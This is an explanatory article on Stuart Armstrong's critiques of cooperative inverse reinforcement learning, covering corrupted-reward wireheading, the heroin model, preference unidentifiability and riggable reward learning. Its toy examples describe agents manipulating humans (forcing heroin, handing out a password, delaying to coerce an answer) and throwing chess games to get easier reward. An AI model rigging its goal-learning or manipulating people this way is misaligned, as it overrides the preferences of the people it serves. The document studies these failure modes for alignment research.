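# Stuart Armstrong's critiques of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games

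## What is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and can such an agent wirehead?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without initially knowing what that person wants. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed it in 2016 to formalize the value alignment problem, which is how to make a machine's aims match those of the people it serves. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued from 2016 onwards that such a machine could still manipulate the person it learns from.

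A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to outcomes or histories, and an agent built around one tries to maximize that number. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer writes the rule, and small mistakes in it can have large effects. Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook describes a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt back out and clean it up again.

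Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes a record of someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that the behaviour would serve well. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons why this is not enough. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning and adopts the reward function it infers will want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, the robot's objective. Second, and more fundamentally, IRL assumes that people go about their tasks efficiently, as though nobody were watching, but a person who wants a robot to learn would slow down, explain things and point out where the spare coffee is.

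### The game

CIRL therefore puts the human and the robot in one game. The game has a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a parameter θ (theta) that represents what the human wants. The starting state and θ are drawn at random before play begins. Both players know the prior distribution of θ, but only the human sees its value. At each step, both players see the current state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. A probability rule then determines the next state, while θ stays fixed. Because the players share one reward, the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, without anyone having to specify teaching or learning as a goal.

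In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Hadfield-Menell called CIRL the simplest base case of an assistance game. "Assistance game" is the later, broader name for games in which a machine helps a person whose goals it must infer.

In the 2016 paper's office-supplies example, a paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human moves first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot starts out thinking every θ equally likely, and expects the human to make two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. If it sees the human make two staples, its belief becomes uniform between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot does best by acting as if θ were that mean. Ninety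 staples are then worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, fifty of each are worth 50, and ninety paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes ninety staples.

A human who knows that the robot is learning can do better than making whatever is worth most at the moment. When θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each item is worth 1, so a human who ignores the robot makes two staples. A robot that expects this kind of human infers only that θ is below one half, uses the mean of 0.25 and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 at the true θ. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot takes θ to be 0.5 and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own choice but gains 4.1 from the robot's. In the optimal solution, the human makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.446 to 0.554.

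Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that every CIRL game has an optimal pair of strategies in which the robot's move depends only on the current state and its belief about θ, so the robot needs no other record of the past. The proof converts the two-player game into a planning problem for a single agent that cannot see everything, which is far easier to solve than a general game of this type.

The result doesn't specify how the robot forms a belief from the human's action. To do that, the robot needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person's reward function produces their behaviour. In the office example, a robot with one human model inferred a mean θ of 1/6 from two staples, while a robot with a different model inferred 1/4 from the same two staples. In the optimal solution, the robot already has the right model because the two players coordinate their strategies before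 the human learns θ. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded that nobody can program real people to follow an agreed strategy.

### Why the design looked safe

An ordinary reinforcement learner tries to maximise the reward signal it receives, and taking control of that signal can be a very effective way to do this. A CIRL robot seems to have no such motive, because its reward depends on θ, which it cannot change. The human's behaviour is only evidence about θ, so the robot would gain nothing by faking that evidence.

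Probability theory supports the intuition through a rule called conservation of expected evidence. Under this rule, an agent's belief before seeing evidence must equal the average of the beliefs it might hold afterward, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose there are two kinds of human, paperclip-lovers and staple-lovers, and the robot puts 60% on the first. Paperclip-lovers make paperclips 90% of the time and staple-lovers 20% of the time, so the robot expects to see paperclips with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If it does, its belief in a paperclip-lover rises to 0.54/0.62, about 87%. If it sees staples, the belief falls to 0.06/0.38, about 16%. The weighted average of these two beliefs is 60%, the same as the robot's initial belief.

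If the robot interferes by hiding most of the staple wire, paperclip-lovers will make paperclips 95% of the time and staple-lovers 80% of the time. Paperclips will then turn up in 89% of cases, but because the robot knows why, seeing them raises its belief that the human is a paperclip-lover only to 64%. Seeing staples, which happens less often, lowers that belief to 27%. The average, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is still 60%. Interference makes the evidence the robot wants more common but weaker in exact proportion, so no action can shift its expected belief.

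However, these averages are calculated with the robot's own probabilities. The rule keeps a robot from expecting to fool itself, but the probabilities may still be wrong.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the Berkeley group found another reassuring property: uncertainty about the human's reward gives a robot a reason to leave its off switch alone, so long as the human decides well. The robot can carry out a plan at once, shut itself down, or wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. If the plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −8 to the human, acting at once is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth 5, because a rational human will block the plan only in the bad case.

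### Everitt's corrupted state

The term "wireheading" goes back to a 1954 experiment. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2013) describes how James Olds and Peter Milner let a rat push a bar that sent current through a wire into the reward centre of its brain. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, applies the word to any agent whose reward mechanism is stimulated directly while its goals in the world go unmet. For a machine that has to infer its goal, the equivalent is inferring a high reward from a corrupted measurement.

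By 2017, researchers disagreed about whether a CIRL agent could wirehead. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes both positions. Some held that the agent is immune because it uses its observations only as evidence and has no incentive to corrupt them. Others answered that the agent never observes the reward function itself, only the human actions that follow from it, and that a faulty channel can corrupt its observation of an action as easily as a reward signal.

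"CIRL Wireheading", a short post by Tom Everitt from 8 August 2017, gave the second camp a worked example. The post often appears in lists of Armstrong's critiques, but LessWrong's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* page lists it under the username tom4everitt, separately from Armstrong's own posts on CIRL. Everitt developed the example with Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind for *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, a paper at IJCAI 2017, a large AI conference. The conference version includes the example and lists Everitt, Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg as authors, with a footnote recognising Marcus Hutter as a further author.

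The example has two states, s₁ and s₂, and the human prefers s₁. The robot can go to s₁, go to s₂, or choose an action w that lets the human decide. In s₁ the human's choices don't affect what happens next, so the robot can't learn from them which state is better. In s₂ one human action tends to lead to s₁ and the other tends to keep them in s₂. But s₂ is corrupted, meaning that the robot's sensors misreport the human's action there. When the human tries to leave, the robot registers an attempt to stay. After letting the human decide for a while, the robot concludes that the human prefers s₂, and from then on it picks the action that keeps them there.

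In the post, the robot knows how often each human action succeeds, so it might notice that the human's supposed attempts to stay ended in s₁ suspiciously often. The paper rules this out by making the success rates unknown to the robot, which leaves it with two explanations.

| | Human prefers | Sensor in s₂ | What the human does in s₂ | Chance of leaving s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis (true) | s₁ | faulty | tries to leave | 50% |
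| Second hypothesis (false) | s₂ | working | tries to stay | 50% |

Both hypotheses predict exactly the same data, a reported attempt to stay followed half the time by a move to s₁. Observation therefore can't distinguish them, and the robot's belief stays at its prior. If it starts out 90% confident that the sensor works, it will still be 90% confident after a thousand rounds, consistent with conservation of expected evidence, and it will keep choosing s₂. Everitt and colleagues assume only that the robot thinks working sensors are more likely than faulty ones, which is reasonable.

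This is an unusual kind of wireheading. The rat pushed the bar to get the current, but Everitt's robot doesn't seek false readings and would avoid s₂ if it knew the truth. It counts as wireheading because the robot ends up in a state where all the evidence indicates high reward but the true reward is low. In a footnote to the longer version, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such a trap has to be much more contrived for a CIRL agent than for an ordinary reinforcement learner, so CIRL agents may be less vulnerable.

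The paper also proves that treating observed reward purely as evidence about true reward does not protect an agent from reward corruption in general. In some environments with ten states open to corruption, two of which may actually be corrupt, such an agent's worst-case loss in the long run is 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1. An agent that simply maximizes observed reward does no worse. Without enough data to find out which states are corrupt, the agent settles in the one that looks best, even though its observed reward may be corrupt.

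An agent can cross-check what it learns about reward. If at most q states are corrupt, it can learn the true reward of a state by observing it from one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states, since the majority of those must be right. CIRL allows little cross-checking because a human action carries information mainly about states a few steps away. In the two-state example, everything the robot can learn about the human's preference comes from s₂. Everitt and colleagues therefore class inverse reinforcement learning as a borderline case, better than ordinary reinforcement learning but worse than methods that use stories or careful human evaluations in the laboratory. Requiring several sources may not be enough either, as Everitt noted in the post, because many corrupted states could give consistent but false information.

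*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a later article, extends this doubt. When people send an agent a large reward to signal that something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that what pleased them was sending the reward, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

Readers of the post raised two objections. One pointed out that the robot can reach a state that the human cannot reach from s₁, and asked what would happen if both had the same actions. Everitt replied that the robot need not be able to travel to s₂, since it could arrive there by chance. The example requires only that the robot can force a stay there and that the human's behaviour in s₁ reveals nothing about s₂. This answers part of the objection, but the example still needs a robot that can reliably stay where the human would rather not be.

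Another commenter disliked the reliance on a sensor error and thought a human who acts against their own preferences would make a better example. Everitt defended the error as plausible, citing adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. He agreed that a human acting irrationally in some state, because of drugs or propaganda, could fit much the same model, but he wanted an example that didn't depend on human irrationality. The post was about a robot wireheading itself, not about a human being wireheaded.

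That second objection is close to a line of argument Armstrong began almost a year earlier in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). The difference is that Armstrong's robot misinterprets human actions it has observed correctly, whereas Everitt's robot observes them incorrectly.

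## How could an agent that treats human values as fixed still manipulate people?

In a post of 15 September 2016, Armstrong criticised CIRL's model of the human, though he thought CIRL was a very good idea and probably essential for safe AI unless someone found a workable alternative, such as a system built to have little impact on the world. CIRL models the human as a player who knows the reward function, and the noise that researchers had added to such models came nowhere near covering the range of human irrationality.

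Armstrong drew a stronger conclusion from this gap, that a CIRL robot would learn manipulatively. Suppose the robot can predict and steer what people do, and assumes they are perfectly rational. It could then force a person to confirm, in words or actions, whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Armstrong thought giving the robot several models of humans, or concepts such as "bias", wouldn't help, because the robot would have the same incentive to distort those. His argument seems to contradict conservation of expected evidence, and readers quickly objected.

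### The replies to the September post

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out that CIRL treats the human's reward function as a historical fact. In her example, the robot thinks there is a 40% chance that the human likes heroin. Heroin is worth 5 to a human who likes it and −5 to one who doesn't, and no heroin is worth 0 to both. The robot expects the human to report their own taste correctly 80% of the time, drugged or not. Giving heroin has an expected value of 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5 = −1, and the robot expects to hear "I like it" with probability 0.44 whether or not it gives the drug, so it doesn't give it. The robot is wrong about what a newly addicted person would say, but this mistake gives it no reason to addict anyone.

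Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, argued that if a robot changes its mind when a drugged human praises the drug, it must have missed that the drug caused the praise. But a robot that misses this has no reason to give the drug in order to hear the praise. Christiano wrote that he could not construct any Bayesian agent (one that updates its beliefs by the rules of probability) that would behave as Armstrong feared. He thought a designer could get this behaviour only by writing the updating rule by hand instead of deriving it from a model of people, or by writing a model in which the robot's actions cause the human's preferences. He didn't expect anyone to do either.

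Armstrong thought most proposals for learning values made one of these mistakes. He imagined a delivery robot whose goal depends on whether the human answers "home" or "office". If the office trip uses more energy, the robot will make the human say "home". But he also gave an answer that uses neither of Christiano's routes. An agent that assumes people are perfectly rational, and fits a reward function to whatever they do, is perfectly Bayesian. If a person is ordered at gunpoint to say they are blissfully happy, a sensible model of humans implies that they are lying, but the rationality assumption implies that they enjoy being threatened. Such an agent believes it cannot influence anyone's preferences, yet it acts just as a manipulator would.

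Taylor suspected that Armstrong's robot used two inconsistent models, P to predict what people will do and Q to infer their values afterwards. Suppose Q is the model from her example, and P correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will say they like it. The robot then expects the human to say so, which under Q would raise its belief that they like heroin from 40% to 0.32/0.44, or about 73%. It therefore values giving heroin at about 2.3 and withholding it at 0, so it gives the heroin. The robot knows beforehand which way its belief will move, which violates conservation of expected evidence. Taylor objected that nobody had advocated such a design, so criticizing it was not a criticism of CIRL.

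Armstrong said this wasn't his model. In his version, people always take the best action under Q, and P predicts that a human will seek more heroin if forced to take it, but not otherwise. The two are perfectly consistent if the human likes heroin only when someone forces it on them. Christiano still found it strange to separate a model that predicts people's behavior from one that infers their values. Armstrong replied that a purely predictive model is useless for working out what people value, so something else has to connect its predictions to their values.

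### The heroin model

Later that month, Armstrong formalized the argument in *Heroin model*. The robot can either force heroin on a human or refrain. The human then strongly seeks heroin, seeks it, is indifferent, avoids it or strongly avoids it. These five responses have negligible value in themselves and matter only as evidence. The human will in fact strongly seek more heroin if the robot forces it on them, and mildly avoid it if left alone.

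The robot considers five simple reward functions (the post calls them utilities), from U(++) for a human who strongly wants heroin to U(−−) for one who strongly wants to avoid it. It also considers compound rewards, which switch between two simple ones depending on whether some event happens. Under U(++,−), the human strongly wants heroin if the robot forces it on them and mildly wants to avoid it if the robot doesn't. Pairing each simple reward with each of the other four gives 20 compound rewards, for 25 functions in total.

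| Reward function | Value of forcing | Value of refraining | Rational response if forced | Rational response if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U(++) | 2 | −2 | strongly seek | strongly seek |
| U(−) | −1 | 1 | avoid | avoid |
| U(−−) | −2 | 2 | strongly avoid | strongly avoid |
| U(++,−) | 2 | 1 | strongly seek | avoid |

The robot models people as rational, so each function predicts the matching response with certainty. Its prior is also sensible, with 45% on U(−), 45% on U(−−) and the remaining 10% spread over the other 23 functions. Even if that whole 10% were on U(++), forcing would be worth 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15, and refraining would be worth 1.15. The actual prior is less favourable to heroin, so forcing scores below −1.15, refraining scores above 1.15, and the robot refrains.

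Now suppose that before acting, the robot learns exactly how people respond in both cases. No simple function fits, since a rational human with U(−) would avoid heroin even after a forced dose. Only U(++,−) fits, so it now has all the probability, up from about 0.4% if the robot had spread its last 10% evenly. Forcing heroin on the human scores 2 and refraining scores 1, so the robot forces it.

Everything the robot learned was true and its predictions are now perfect, but its model of the human is wrong. Forced heroin overwrites what the person wanted, so they would seek more of it whatever their reward function had been. A robot that understood this would learn nothing from the craving. It would learn only from the undrugged human's mild avoidance of heroin, which is evidence mostly for U(−). Under U(−), forcing heroin is worth −1 and refraining is worth 1. Observation can't correct the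 mistaken model, because any behaviour will look rational under some compound reward. The robot behaved well when it knew less because its prior favoured simple reward functions, and better data forced it to abandon them.

Forbidding compound rewards would cause other errors. One reader suggested replacing the heroin with a single sock. A person who receives one sock and then looks for another shows the same pattern of behaviour, but here the compound preference is reasonable.

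Christiano's argument doesn't apply to this model, though the model doesn't refute it. The robot is already certain what the human wants by the time it acts, so it doesn't drug anyone to obtain favourable evidence, and it believes it is helping. Armstrong argued that the human ends up in the same position as if the robot had set out to change their preferences.

### Taylor's objection

Taylor said the model made the argument much clearer, but then found a gap in it. The human never decides whether the robot forces heroin on them, so their behaviour shows what they want within each branch but not which branch they prefer. Adding a constant to one branch of a compound reward therefore changes no predictions about their behaviour.

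Taylor used a constant of 1,000, but 3 is enough. Subtracting 3 from the forced branch of U(++,−) makes forcing worth −1, while refraining is still worth 1. The human behaves as before, but the robot now refrains. Only one function fits in Armstrong's analysis because his list of 25 leaves out this shifted version. If the robot considers both versions and gives the original a probability w, forcing is worth 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1, which beats refraining only when w is above two thirds. None of the five human responses can change w, so the robot's choice depends on its prior.

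Armstrong replied that we always need to normalise utility functions, or put them on a common scale, before comparing them, and that a good procedure might also fix the scale between branches. But reasonable procedures give different results. The table centres each simple function on zero, and forcing wins by 2 to 1. If each simple function's best outcome counts as 0 instead, both actions are worth 0 under the compound reward, and the robot has no reason to prefer either. Whether normalisation preserves Armstrong's result therefore depends on a choice that the human's behaviour doesn't settle.

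Taylor suggested using the human's efforts to set the scale. Suppose forcing heroin on the human always causes some event X, which the human can also affect. A rational human who prefers the heroin branch will try to make X happen, and one who prefers the other branch will try to prevent it. If the human does neither, the robot should conclude that the branches are about equally good, so it gains nothing by causing X. Armstrong answered that the strength of the craving could measure the reward in the heroin branch. Taylor asked why craving should indicate a high reward for getting heroin instead of a penalty for going without it, and Armstrong conceded the point.

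Her test would work well for a forced injection, because most people would resist it, whereas a rational human with the unshifted U(++,−) would hold out an arm. The test is weaker for influence that people don't notice, because they can't resist it.

### Why watching people is not enough

An obvious fix is to have the robot learn what people want and how they are irrational at the same time. A commenter on Armstrong's September post, who had talked with Hadfield-Menell, reported that Hadfield-Menell was already planning to work on this. Taylor had warned in the same thread that it might fail, because no amount of data would distinguish humans who like apples from humans who don't but irrationally act as if they did.

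Christiano described the same obstacle in an essay on what he called the easy goal inference problem. He argued that nobody knew how to extract a reasonable account of what a person wants, even with unlimited computing power and a table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. A more accurate model of people only brings the robot closer to imitating them, including their mistakes.

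Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a formal version of this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which is a rule for turning reward functions into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p applied to R gives what the person does. For any behaviour and any reward function, a compatible planner exists, because a planner can ignore the reward function and simply produce the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

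Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* has a small example. An agent H keeps pressing button 0 until an outsider presses a button called X. H then switches to button 1, and it switches again each time the outsider presses X. At least three reward functions fit:

- H values pressing button 0, and X works like coercive brain surgery.
- H values pressing button 1, and X frees it from an annoying obligation.
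- H has a compound reward, and X changes which button it enjoys.

A helper with access to X should leave it alone in the first case and press it once at the start in the second. In the third, pressing it makes no difference, provided H enjoys the two buttons equally. That short description is H's entire program, so no further observation could settle which case is correct.

Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and showed that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair compatible with the behaviour. In one, the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, at every moment the person wants to do exactly what they are doing. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also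 leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the program almost no longer, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, but they argue for this only informally. The sign reversal doesn't depend on this conjecture. They propose giving the robot "normative assumptions", for example about what counts as a mistake, which it could not learn from observation alone. In a later discussion, Armstrong said he wanted to make inverse reinforcement learning work, not abandon it.

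Later researchers have mostly studied how much a designer has to assume. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that treating a systematically irrational person as noisy can be worse than keeping the prior. But with a correct model of the person, an irrational person's behaviour can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational person's could. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives exact conditions for how far someone's behaviour can depart from each standard human model before the inferred reward is wrong.

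Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, by Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, one of CIRL's designers, studies people who are still learning to act well. It proves that a robot can reliably infer their preferences in some settings but not in others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* cites a condition that determines the reward exactly. The researcher must already know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. This would determine Taylor's constant, but only by supplying the missing information in advance. None of these results removes the need for an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to what they want.

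### Manipulation inside CIRL's own definition

The heroin model was only "CIRL-style". In a later post, *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, Armstrong used the formal game itself, in which θ represents what the human wants. He supposed that nothing in the starting state earns any reward and that the players' first actions have no effect on which state comes next. The robot's first move ought to be irrelevant. However, one of its possible first moves, a′, manipulates the human, for instance through drugs, propaganda or brain surgery. After a′ the human follows the best policy for a different parameter, θ′. After any other first move they follow the best policy for θ. If I′ equals 1 when the robot plays a′ and 0 otherwise, the human's policy is

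π = I′ π(θ′) + (1 − I′) π(θ).

The robot can predict this compound policy without knowing θ or θ′, and can interpret the policy in two ways. The first is to treat the human as partly irrational, with θ as the true parameter and the behaviour after a′ as a malfunction. This is correct, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that the robot can't infer it from behaviour alone. If the robot could already recognise all its manipulative actions, there would be no problem to solve.

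Alternatively, the robot can treat the human as fully rational and give them a compound reward. The post prints the two parameters the wrong way round here. To match the policy above, the formula has to be

R(θ″) = I′ R(θ′) + (1 − I′) R(θ).

CIRL as defined doesn't allow this function, because the reward may depend only on the current state and actions, and I′ depends on a past move. Under that definition, the robot in effect chooses the human's reward with its first move. If a designer lets rewards depend on the whole history, θ″ becomes a legitimate parameter. The robot then only updates its beliefs about a fixed fact, so technically it can't bias anything.

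Armstrong finds three problems with this second interpretation. First, it is false, since the human knows θ and not θ″. Second, the robot still chooses the reward in practice, because it will play a′ whenever it expects R(θ′) to be easier to maximise than R(θ). The third problem is that multiplying a reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, never changes which policy is best. The human's behaviour is therefore equally compatible with

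I′ [c R(θ′) + d] + (1 − I′) [e R(θ) + f]

for any positive c and e and any d and f. The constants d and f are Taylor's objection in general form. She had used it to show that Armstrong couldn't predict manipulation, and he now used it to show that a designer couldn't rule manipulation out. Both conclusions follow, because the robot's choice depends on its prior over these constants.

A designer could also set the constants so that both branches have the same expected value and the robot gains nothing from a′. But the designer would have to know which rewards are compound, and the mathematics doesn't distinguish them from plain ones. If R(θ‴) is the reward that switches the opposite way, to θ after a′ and to θ′ otherwise, then the plain reward R(θ) equals I′ R(θ‴) + (1 − I′) R(θ″), which has the same form as the compound reward. A preference for simplicity might help, but Armstrong wasn't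 sure, because a creature that only wants its opioid receptors stimulated is much simpler than a real human.

The human could also avoid the manipulation by using their first move to signal that they prefer θ to θ′. This would require them to foresee the manipulation and have a rich enough way to communicate their objection.

A robot may be unsafe even if it thinks the compound reward is very unlikely. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider a robot that can replace the human's policy with one that perfectly pursues a reward of the robot's choosing. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the human has a plain reward, worth 10 if the robot leaves them alone and 9.5 if it interferes. It gives a 1% probability to a compound reward that would be worth 100 if it interferes. Interfering is then worth 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100, about 10.4, so the robot interferes. This requires a substitute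 reward that is very easy to satisfy and can be pursued with little loss to the original reward. If the human isn't fully rational, the robot has a reason to interfere even without the compound reward, because it can do better by turning them into a perfect pursuer of their own reward.

One reader of *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* doubted that the game can represent manipulation. Both players see the whole state, so it can't include the human's inner condition, and a realistic version would need a hidden human state that the robot's actions can change. The game still allows Armstrong's compound policy, because policies may depend on past moves, but no optimal human would follow it. Another reader thought these failings were minor, since an AI can hardly work out what someone wants if that person can't. Armstrong replied that he considered the problem fundamental.

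## When can an agent rig the process by which it learns its goal?

Armstrong's post *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that controls access to the private part of an internet forum. The bot earns reward for admitting users who have a right to enter, and users count as having that right if they know a password. Nothing goes wrong if the bot can only check what people type, or if it can also send one fixed message asking for the password. But if it can send any message, its best strategy is to tell every user the password and then let them in.

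The bot is supposed to find out whether a user knows the password, but it can now make the answer yes. Armstrong calls this rigging, and considers it a form of wireheading to which machines that learn values are especially prone. Unlike Everitt's robot, which ended up with false readings by bad luck, this bot has a motive to rig the result. One reader replied, correctly, that knowing a password is a poor proxy for being authorised, but a better test would help only if the bot's messages couldn't affect its result.

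### Two conditions on learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues made the idea precise in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020). "Online" means that the agent pursues its goal while still learning what the goal is. In their model, the agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this for a fixed number of turns. The full record is a history, h. An environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation based on the actions and observations so far. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it has a prior, ξ, over the possible environments.

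A learning process, ρ, is any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions once the history is complete:

P(R | h, ρ).

The definition is deliberately broad. An agent that writes a goal on the ground and then reads it back has a learning process in this sense. Reward functions can be averaged like numbers, so each history also has an expected reward function,

e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) R, summed over the reward functions R.

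The process is unriggable if the agent's policy π makes no difference to the average of e(h). More exactly, for any partial history g that the agent might have reached, the quantity

Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) e(h), summed over complete histories h,

has to be the same for every π. The agent may still choose how much to find out, but it can't expect to push the answer one way. Conservation of expected evidence guarantees this for ordinary beliefs about a fixed fact. A designer who writes ρ by hand has no such guarantee.

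The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, and the agent's view of its goal comes entirely from its view of the environment:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ), summed over environments μ.

The agent's actions can then reveal the goal but can't determine it.

### The child and the two parents

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the child gets 10 by adopting the banker reward function and 1 by adopting the doctor reward function. In what follows, only the child's beliefs about the parents change, while the learning rule stays the same.

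| What the child believes | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| The answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be banker or doctor | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 10 | 1 | riggable |

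When the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. When the child knows that they disagree, there is no such fact to learn, so the child chooses the goal by choosing which parent to ask.

The middle case has the same expected rewards as the first, but no rule η can produce it. In one possible world, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of the banker goal, and a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of the doctor goal. Each child still thinks this world possible, so η would have to assign it the banker goal to match the first child and the doctor goal to match the second, and it can't do both.

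In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey compared uninfluenceable learning to a treatment in a medical trial that has no effect on any patient, and unriggable learning to one whose effects average out to zero. In the middle case, the choice of parent changes the child's career in half of the possible worlds, but equally often in each direction.

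That balance holds only if the child thinks the two kinds of disagreement are equally likely, as Armstrong pointed out in a later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*. Suppose the child reads the mother's diary and now gives her an 80% chance of saying banker. Asking her is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, while asking the father is still worth 5.5, so the process has become riggable. If the parents are known to agree, the diary changes the child's expectations of both equally.

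An agent can also rig some rules that sound cautious. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong imagines an AI that must find out whether humans prefer cake or death by questioning two guards, one truthful and one a liar. Its rule is to investigate until it is 99% sure which guard is truthful, then ask that guard and accept the answer. Suppose it is 98% sure, expects to hear "cake", and would find death easier to maximise. Its best move is to stop investigating, since at 99% it would have to commit to cake. With enough power, it could use the delay to force the guard to say "death".

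### Rewarded for losing at chess

A coin toss will decide which side an agent plays in a chess game. If it plays white, its reward function is 1 for a white win and 0 otherwise. If it plays black, its reward function is 0 for a white win and 1 otherwise. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that if it plays white, it will be rewarded when white fails to win.

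The process is unriggable because each reward function has probability one half with or without the swap. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Suppose the agent wins 60% of the games it tries to win and can lose 95% of the games it tries to lose. Ignoring draws, the swap raises its expected reward from 0.6 to 0.95. The swap pairs each goal with the wrong side of the board, but this doesn't change the average over goals.

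Armstrong had found a milder version in 2017, in *Uninfluenceable learning agents*. An agent can wait for a human to choose between two goals, or choose one at random itself. If the human is equally likely to choose either, the random choice introduces no bias. The agent may still prefer to choose at random when the human is slow, because it learns its goal sooner, but the human then has no say in the goal.

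### The theorems

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If the goal depends only on the environment, then what the agent expects to believe about its goal depends only on what it expects to believe about the environment. By conservation of expected evidence, its plans can't change that expectation.

The converse holds if the designer may enlarge the set of environments. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one in which every observation has the same probability as before and every history has the same expected reward function. An agent therefore has the same optimal behaviour under either process. In a later post, Armstrong explains this with a ghost that decides in advance which career the child should have, then possesses whichever parent the child asks and gives that answer. The child can't tell this apart from two parents with independent,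 evenly balanced opinions, but the ghost's decision is now a single underlying fact for the child to discover.

In this example, the paper's own construction needs only some odd reward functions. If R_B and R_D are the banker and doctor rewards, a world where both parents would say "banker" is assigned the reward 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D, worth 14.5. A world where they disagree is assigned the average, 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D, worth 5.5. A child who hears "banker" from the mother thinks these two worlds are equally likely, and the average of their rewards is exactly R_B, worth 10. In other cases the construction needs impossible environments. If both parents write down their answers beforehand and the child sees both after choosing, the proof has to include worlds where the child's choice changes what the parents had already written.

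This equivalence makes the weaker condition look better, but it also makes the stronger one less reassuring. The chess agent must have an uninfluenceable counterpart, and one is easy to find. Suppose a hidden fact settles in advance which colour the agent should want to win, and the swap changes the side it plays instead of its goal. Every history has the same probability and leads to the same reward function as before, so this agent also swaps and throws the game. A designer who allows strange enough environments can therefore satisfy the stronger condition without changing the agent's behaviour.

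The remaining theorem is that an agent with an unriggable learning process never sacrifices reward with certainty, meaning it never chooses a policy when another is guaranteed to do better by every reward function it might learn. To see why, suppose it did. For each reward function, choose a threshold between the worst result of the better policy and the best result of the worse one. Because the process is unriggable, the average threshold is the same under both policies. The better policy always scores above the threshold for the reward function learned, and the worse one always scores below it, so the better policy has a higher average reward and the worse one can't have been optimal.

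If a process is riggable, some relabelling of its reward functions makes the agent sacrifice reward in this way. At some point two actions, a and b, must lead to different expected goals. The rewards can be relabelled so that the goal produced by a gives 1 after a and 2 after b, while the goal produced by b gives −1 after a and 0 after b. Action b is better by one point under either goal. But the agent gets 1 if it takes a and acquires a's goal, and 0 if it takes b and acquires b's goal, so it takes a.

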